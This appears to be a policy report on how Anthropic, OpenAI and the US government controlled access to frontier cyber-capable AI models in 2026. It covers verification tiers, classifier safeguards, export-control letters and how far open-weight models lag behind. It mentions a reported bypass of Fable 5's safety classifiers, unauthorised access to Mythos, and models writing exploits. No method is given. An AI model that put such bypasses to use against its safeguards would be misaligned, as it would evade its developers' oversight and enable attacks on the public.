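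In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### How a user gets in

Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which at first had one level and covered only the company's less capable models. In October 2026 it added three tiers and the Mythos models, and moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the new rules.

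The company first chooses a tier. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, but penetration testing needs Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids or transfers between banks.

Next, an administrator proves the company's identity by showing a government photo ID, taking a live selfie if asked, and giving the company's address and registration number. An established testing firm can prove its purpose with a single accreditation. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. It must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use.

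Anthropic aims to answer applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. An applicant that qualifies for Defense Access gets it while waiting. After approval, up to 75 people from the named team can use the models for authorised attacks and for writing exploits, which are working methods for taking advantage of a flaw. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data stay forbidden in every tier, and the biology safeguards stay on.

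This approval covers only the company's own systems. The company needs another approval to serve clients, which is its whole business. With that approval, it may give clients finished work that its staff have reviewed, but clients cannot query the model themselves.

OpenAI asks for less evidence at the start and relies more on its contract. The table compares the two programmes, using OpenAI's levels from May and its published terms.

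| | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations. The most permissive model started with defenders of critical infrastructure | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three |
| Checks | Government ID, business details and a description of the planned use | Government ID and business details, plus evidence of past work for the higher tiers |
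| What it unlocks | Malware analysis and checking of patches, then authorised penetration testing | Similar defensive work, then penetration testing and exploit writing, then tests of critical infrastructure |
| What the company records | Automatic monitoring for misuse, with possible limits on customers who want no stored records | Stored records for most members, with human review of automatic warnings |
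| How access ends | OpenAI may suspend or end it at its sole discretion, without a refund | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies |

OpenAI forbids customers to share or resell their access and requires them to report any suspected misuse immediately. If someone uses a customer's login to break the terms and harms a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. An identity check gives both companies someone to hold responsible, though it cannot reveal what a person intends.

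OpenAI is stricter in biology than in security. In April it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life-science research, for approved business customers in the United States. Eligible organisations elsewhere had to wait until September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). For less restricted use of its ordinary models in biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a channel for reporting misconduct and safeguards against disloyal staff, and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. An independent biologist therefore cannot qualify for either biology programme, although a freelance bug hunter can qualify for the security programme. The difference is reasonable, since it is much easier to fix software flaws than to protect people from a new virus.

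### What Glasswing's members found

On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain.

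| Stage, by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| High or critical severity, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers, including some unchecked ones | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic thought it had missed some patches, but several maintainers said they were overloaded and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

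Glasswing's members could have found the same flaws if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone, but restricting access gave them time to fix those flaws before attackers had the model. The value of that time depends on how far ahead of other models Mythos Preview was, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined in June.

Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests, most of which measure skill at writing exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on general release in April, was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that the sceptics who had called the two models equal were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Glasswing's members received.

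The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded in May among 21 notable organisations were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But spending on the search had also jumped, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

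This supports withholding the model, because an attacker needs a working exploit as well as a flaw. It is weaker evidence that defenders needed Mythos Preview in particular. Anthropic might have achieved much of Glasswing's results by giving away $100 million worth of use of its public models.

### Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that blocked certain subjects. Glasswing's members could use the same model with its security safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

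Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers, separate AI systems that checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user was told. Anthropic kept records of all use for 30 days to help it detect attacks spread over many requests. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

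More than 95% of sessions never switched to the older model. That average doesn't show how often security engineers or biologists were switched, though their ordinary work falls in the flagged subjects. Anthropic had set the classifiers to catch most biology and chemistry requests, harmless or not. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the company would block some harmless requests at first and was working on this.

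On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it said it had built them. Its outside testers had found no general way around them, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The public had access to the new design for three days before a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw both models.

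Most customers were better off with Fable 5 than excluded from Glasswing. A small hospital's security team gained less, because it still could not use the model's full abilities for the work it most needed to do.

### Objections to company gatekeeping

According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access might find flaws or build products that its rivals could not match. The AI companies also benefit, because they can sell a dangerous ability and take credit for restricting it.

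OpenAI's answer is to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate more of the decisions. Its first public list of participants, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), still looks much like Glasswing's. All 17 companies are American, eight are large financial firms, and five were also Glasswing launch partners. OpenAI did give grants to smaller security firms.

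Anthropic argues that repairs to widely used software protect everyone who relies on it, so a shop owner with no connection to Glasswing still benefits from a safer browser. This is a good reason to start with the makers of shared software, but these repairs do not help a town whose water plant runs on its own badly configured system. In June, when about 200 organisations had access, Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. StateScoop reported that the company later offered up to $15 million in credits to US state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

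Restricting access to a few organisations also did not fully work. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that a small group gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the programme, and that Anthropic was investigating.

Foreign organisations have a further reason to worry, because Anthropic now reviews every application for its highest tier together with the US government. A European company that tests power grids may therefore need approval from a US supplier that is consulting the US government. Glasswing's June expansion did, however, reportedly include NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

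*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons for tiered access. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what rejected applicants can do. When each company invents its own system, outside researchers may not know what kind of access they have. RUSI expects countries left without access to build their own models or turn to open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. It also warns that without a common standard to point to, a company negotiating alone will find it harder to resist government pressure over what it offers and to whom.

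Anthropic's October rules partly answer the question about criteria. They do less for rejected applicants, who may reapply to the same company after seven days. An earlier version of the rules, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, said that the company would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake, and offered a form for appealing to Anthropic itself.

Toh and Jain would take the decision about who gets a model away from developers. They propose three tiers: one for learning, open to anyone; one for research and business, with checks that increase with capability; and one for frontier models, open only to vetted organisations. An assessor would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the harm possible in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a developer could not get a powerful model into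 the open tier by calling it educational.

They consider leaving these ratings to developers, who are quick but not independently checked, or to regulators, whom they expect to be slow and imprecise. They prefer independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, working to a common international standard. This would remove the developers' conflict of interest, and rejected applicants would no longer depend on the seller's judgement. The evaluators would need early access to each model and enough skilled staff to test it within weeks, since Anthropic began selling Fable 5 nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing's, but in June it was still choosing Glasswing's members.

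## The US government takes control of access, June to November 2026

While OpenAI and Anthropic were choosing their own trusted users, the US government claimed a role in deciding who got access. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to show the government their strongest models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. By August the administration had finished a procedure for reviewing new models, which it refused to publish.

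### The order of 2 June

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to test how good AI models are at hacking and related work. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Because the threshold is based only on cyber capabilities, a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below it.

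The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It would let a developer ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners jointly with the government. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends when the first outside organisations get the model. Trump had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies down relative to China, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

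The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means that the section creates no licensing power, but it leaves intact any power that Congress has granted elsewhere, such as export control. R Street reads the disclaimer as a ban on such requirements, which is broader than its wording. Under another clause, the order gives nobody a right to enforce in court, so a developer could not sue to hold officials to the disclaimer.

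Other parts of the order were meant to help defenders. The Department of Homeland Security had to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and patches are distributed. This might relieve the overloaded maintainers who had asked Anthropic to slow down. The government announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July but did not name the companies taking part.

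The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join, and that 30 days may be too short to find every risk. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal computer systems would make those systems a target.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had worked with the government since April on the order's approach, and US officials had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those on the company's own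 staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed in court by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued for government records. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

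It was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company at once, and Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the new letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The less restricted model returned first because Commerce trusted its users. The public still could not use the version with stronger safeguards.

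Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work with government testers, provide computing for government research and share its reports on misuse before publishing them. The law firm HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality.

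### Two accounts of the flaw

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government.

Rozenshtein recounts the administration's version, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly turned to export controls after the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for damaging the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

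Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had produced nothing dangerous. It gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and every one matched Fable 5's most worrying result. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

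Anthropic has the better evidence on what the bypass added, since it named the models it compared and the government published nothing. If weaker models could do the same work, the bypass added almost no risk. The government could still reasonably have worried that a partial bypass would lead to a complete one, because the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was of a class that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell in April. Anthropic had also said that someone would probably find a general way around the safeguards eventually.

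But that worry applied to other developers' models too, and Commerce sent them no similar orders. Anthropic argued that applying such a standard to everyone would stop nearly all frontier model releases.

An earlier dispute made the singling out of Anthropic look worse. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's products after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal judge later described the administration's record justifying those actions as "slim". This history gave outsiders a reason to want the evidence behind Commerce's action in June, but they did not get it. The history does not prove that Commerce acted out of spite,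 and Commerce did have a report from a credible company at the time.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Before June 2026, no government had used export controls to stop people from using a hosted model. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have meant to control: the weights, dangerous answers, or any use of the model. The table applies each reading to four hypothetical people who are neither American citizens nor green-card holders.

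| Person | Control on weights | Control on dangerous answers | Control on any use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic engineer in San Francisco who works with the weights | Needs a licence | Needs one for those answers | Needs a licence |
| An engineer at another San Francisco company who uses Fable 5 to write software | Unaffected | Usually unaffected | Needs a licence |
| A translator at the Lisbon firm | Unaffected | Unaffected | Needs a licence |
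| A hacker abroad who asks for help building a controlled hacking tool | Unaffected | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

Commerce chose the broadest reading, which is also the hardest to defend.

The department cited two legal provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers items that the military-intelligence services of China, Russia and certain other countries might use. Harvard Law Review found it odd that Commerce relied on this rule to exclude every foreign national, and that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use. Commerce could argue that a user anywhere might pass the model's answers to Chinese intelligence, but that reasoning would extend the rule to anything an American company sells abroad.

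The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It fits better because the statute lists notifying a single exporter as an example of such a control. However, it applies to exports, so Commerce would still have to show that using Fable 5 was an export.

The letter described two kinds of export. The first was sending or taking the model out of the United States, but the weights stayed on their servers when someone abroad typed a question. The second was a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS, the department's export-control office, explained in 2016 that being able to access a technology does not count as a release, because the technology has not been revealed to that person. Users of Fable 5 see its answers but not its weights, architecture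 or code. BIS had also treated cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines, as a service outside its regulations.

According to the Harvard Law Review, the government will probably argue that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because a rival can train its own model on enough of the answers, a process called distillation. But the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously work backwards from it to something like the original source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, access to a model should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

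The comparison is imperfect, because companies have distilled models on an industrial scale and benefited from it. But that took millions of requests, and the letter barred even a person who wanted to ask one question. The government had acted over hacking and had not accused the excluded users of copying the model.

Rozenshtein's theory about answers avoids the problem of release. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build one, Anthropic would certainly have released that explanation. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the two models but no particular kind of answer, and that answers nobody has yet requested are at most potential access. The theory could therefore support an order to block certain answers, which Anthropic's classifiers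 were already meant to block. To justify a complete ban on this theory, Commerce would have to show that the classifiers did not work, which was the point in dispute.

In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. A judge might give it less weight, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already has. BIS avoided the question in its November rule on remote computing by requiring a licence for the chips themselves.

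Commerce had few better options. Control-list entry 4E091, left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, did not cover hosted access. Sanctions law covers more, and the Treasury already uses it to ban some cloud services to Russia. But it protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and it has no tool as quick as an "is informed" letter.

Anthropic also had a possible defence under the exemption for published software. Harvard Law Review finds this defence plausible because Fable 5 was widely available. It seems weak, though, because customers could use the model but had no right to copy it or pass it on.

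Only one lawsuit gave a judge the chance to settle these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its software on Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export-control law. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion said it would also seek an injunction. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed, which removed most of what Legion had asked the court to undo. In September Protect Democracy cited the case only as a complaint and mentioned no ruling. Anthropic had more at stake than any customer but never challenged the controls in court. It got its models back in 18 days by negotiating, and it was preparing to go public.

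### GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners at first. OpenAI restricted the model without being ordered to. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

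On 26 June, the day Commerce relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which companies were taking part. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

The limit applied to all three versions of the model, although OpenAI rated the middle one, Terra, as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy. Concern about new abilities can explain why officials wanted to hold back Sol, the strongest version, but not why they would hold back Terra, whose main advantage over GPT-5.5 was that it cost half as much.

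OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to the precedent. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes the company's view that this "kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners, among others. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for general release. The delay lasted only 12 days, but a request is harder to challenge than an order. Legion could ask a judge to strike down the letter to Anthropic, but customers waiting for GPT-5.6 had no order to contest, because the delay was OpenAI's own decision.

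### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. Fortune (2026) reported that officials went through it on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. Most of what is publicly known about its contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The table compares the order with their account in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

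| Question | Executive order | Reported framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Who judges them? | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review |
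| When? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review, preferably of a version close to the final one |
| Under what protection? | Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' use |
| Who gets early access? | Partners whom the developer and government choose together | Unknown |

The framework leaves out open-weight models and states that it does not restrict them once released. Companies with less advanced closed models will probably fall outside it too.

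Even the companies that were briefed could not keep a copy of the framework. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials forbade them to scan or photograph the document, so they had to rely on memory. The final version contained no procedure for telling the public about harm that a model causes before its release. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some in the industry feared companies without a briefing would stay out because they knew too little about what they would be joining.

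The order already classifies the tests, and there is a good argument for keeping them secret. If developers knew exactly where the hacking threshold lay, one could tune a model to score just below it, and hostile governments could learn which abilities worried the NSA most. But the order does not classify the rules for handling models or choosing partners. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official defended withholding those rules only by saying that the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

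The public also began to learn less from the government's own tests. Gizmodo reported that in June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the executive order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the pause (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

On 7 August Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, and on 1 September it sued four agencies. By then only the National Cyber Director's office had addressed the substance of the request, saying that a response would take more than 20 days. In October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covered, who had access to it and how it affected sharing models with foreign governments. It was also unclear what a developer must do if the reviewers object to a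 release.

### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who compiled that list, had argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary in name only. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's models, and then waited for permission to sell it widely. Without published rules, Conner writes, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a rival's.

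Like the left-leaning Center for American Progress, think tanks that usually oppose regulation were critical. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) judged the June letter against four principles in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. People should be able to know the rules, but the public learned of this order from Anthropic. The rules should be known in advance, but few had expected the government to use export law this way. Officials should act only where they have clear authority, which was doubtful here. They should also treat like cases alike, but other developers with similar models received no letters.

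R Street added that access to a model is harder to control than chips. Inspectors can count chips by serial number and visit the building that houses them, but a user can hide their location, and an American can forward a model's answers to a foreigner. R Street also worried that any later administration could use the same tool against a company it disliked.

The administration's defenders can point out that the framework is not binding, that Commerce restored access to Anthropic's models within three weeks, and that the government needs some way to act when it learns of a danger after release. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, though with protection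 against arbitrary decisions.

For the few companies at the frontier, "de facto licensing" is still a fair description. Lutnick used the language of licensing when he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A developer can decline a review, but it knows that Commerce may respond with a letter that takes effect the same evening. Two judges in the Bernstein case objected to encryption licensing because officials had unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, but that system at least had published rules, unlike this one.

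### Allies and foreign customers

The June letter made no exception for allies. The shutdown cut off Project Glasswing's foreign members along with everyone else, and the relief granted on 26 June covered only US organisations. When Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the government to restore access for Glasswing's remaining domestic and international members.

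Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment on whether foreign governments could become trusted partners under the new framework, and that Britain did not respond. The question mattered to Britain's AI Security Institute, which already did safety work on American models and had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

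R Street expected the episode to persuade other countries to build their own AI or find other suppliers, since Washington had shown that it could withdraw a model without giving a reason. Few of them have the money and chips to build a frontier model, but a business can change suppliers much sooner than a country can build one. HSF Kramer advised companies that depend on American AI to review their contracts and plan for a sudden loss of access. The Lisbon firm could sign up with a second provider, but if that provider were also American, another letter could cut off the firm's access again. Downloading an open-weight model would avoid that risk.

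## Open-weight models catch up, and Washington and Beijing respond, 2026

A business that replaces a hosted American model with an open-weight one no longer depends on the Commerce Department, but it usually gets a weaker model. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in 2026 mostly fall between four and ten months, depending on the tests and what counts as catching up. In 2024, NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway."

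### How a score becomes a number of months

Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on its index of many tests. For January to May 2026, it put the average gap at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day, Epoch AI finds the best open-weight model available by then and counts the days since the best closed model was last at or below that level. The average of these counts is its published estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

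Tiny differences in score can change the measured lag by months. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94, while GPT-5, released the previous August, scored 150.00. On scores alone, that 0.06-point gap put GLM-5.1 eight months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days later and scored 151.60. That beat GPT-5 but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025 and scored 153.45, so Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind.

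Epoch AI allows for error in the scores by recalculating the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule shortens the measured lag, which would average six months if open-weight models had to have the higher score.

CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing unit, estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the two determine how likely the model is to solve the task:

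probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then scales the ability scores so that each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The American model most like DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

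DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied a lag of only two months. CAISI's results show how much the choice matters.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly kept secret (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
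| Rewriting programs in another language, kept secret (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

The gap is wide on both tests whose questions are secret. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open-weight models were about four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. But the widest gap is on the hacking challenges, which are public, so secrecy is only part of the explanation. Easy tests also hide differences, because two models that both score 96% have almost no room to differ.

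Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often use a copy of a Chinese developer's model hosted by another company, so that the developer doesn't see their questions, but the model scores lower if the host configures it badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's model on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

All these estimates leave out closed models that outsiders cannot test. Epoch AI notes that leading developers do not always release their best models, which makes the true lag longer. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after that, the true lag is seven months.

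### The lag in hacking skills

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model may fail there from poor planning even if it knows enough about hacking. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

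CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's hacking skills to Opus 4.6, but its overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In October, Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so these figures do not show that the lag grew over the summer.

AISI's July comparison came too early to include an open-weight rival to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April. Moonshot published the weights of one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that on three new simulated networks the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 had in June. Defenders therefore had about seven months from the start of Project Glasswing before anyone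 with enough chips could run a model of this class without the developer's supervision.

Weaker models already put pressure on defenders. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Finding and fixing a flaw early is less useful if the fix takes weeks to reach users.

### What Kimi K3 changed

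When Commerce blocked foreigners from Claude Fable 5 in June, the open-weight models then available were clearly weaker. On 16 July, eight days after the government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, in tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and cost 40% less. Until then, American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to 12 months.

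*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was still well behind the newest frontier models at hacking. According to TechInformed, the British and American government testers tried K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best comparison models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. The testers could run only some of their usual evaluations on K3, so their overall estimate was uncertain.

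Few people could run K3 at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than the memory of nine Nvidia H200 chips. Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers within days. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other companies supply the chips, so the model can spread far beyond what Moonshot could host.

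K3 weakened the case for withdrawing a whole American model, as Commerce had done in June. A foreign company that uses AI to write websites or translate contracts could now download something almost as good, so the main effect of a ban would be to lose the American developer a customer. A ban could still delay foreign access to comparable hacking abilities by some months. Blocking particular abilities, as Anthropic's classifiers are meant to do, fits this situation better than blocking all use by foreigners. An essay in Lawfare went further and called it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead.

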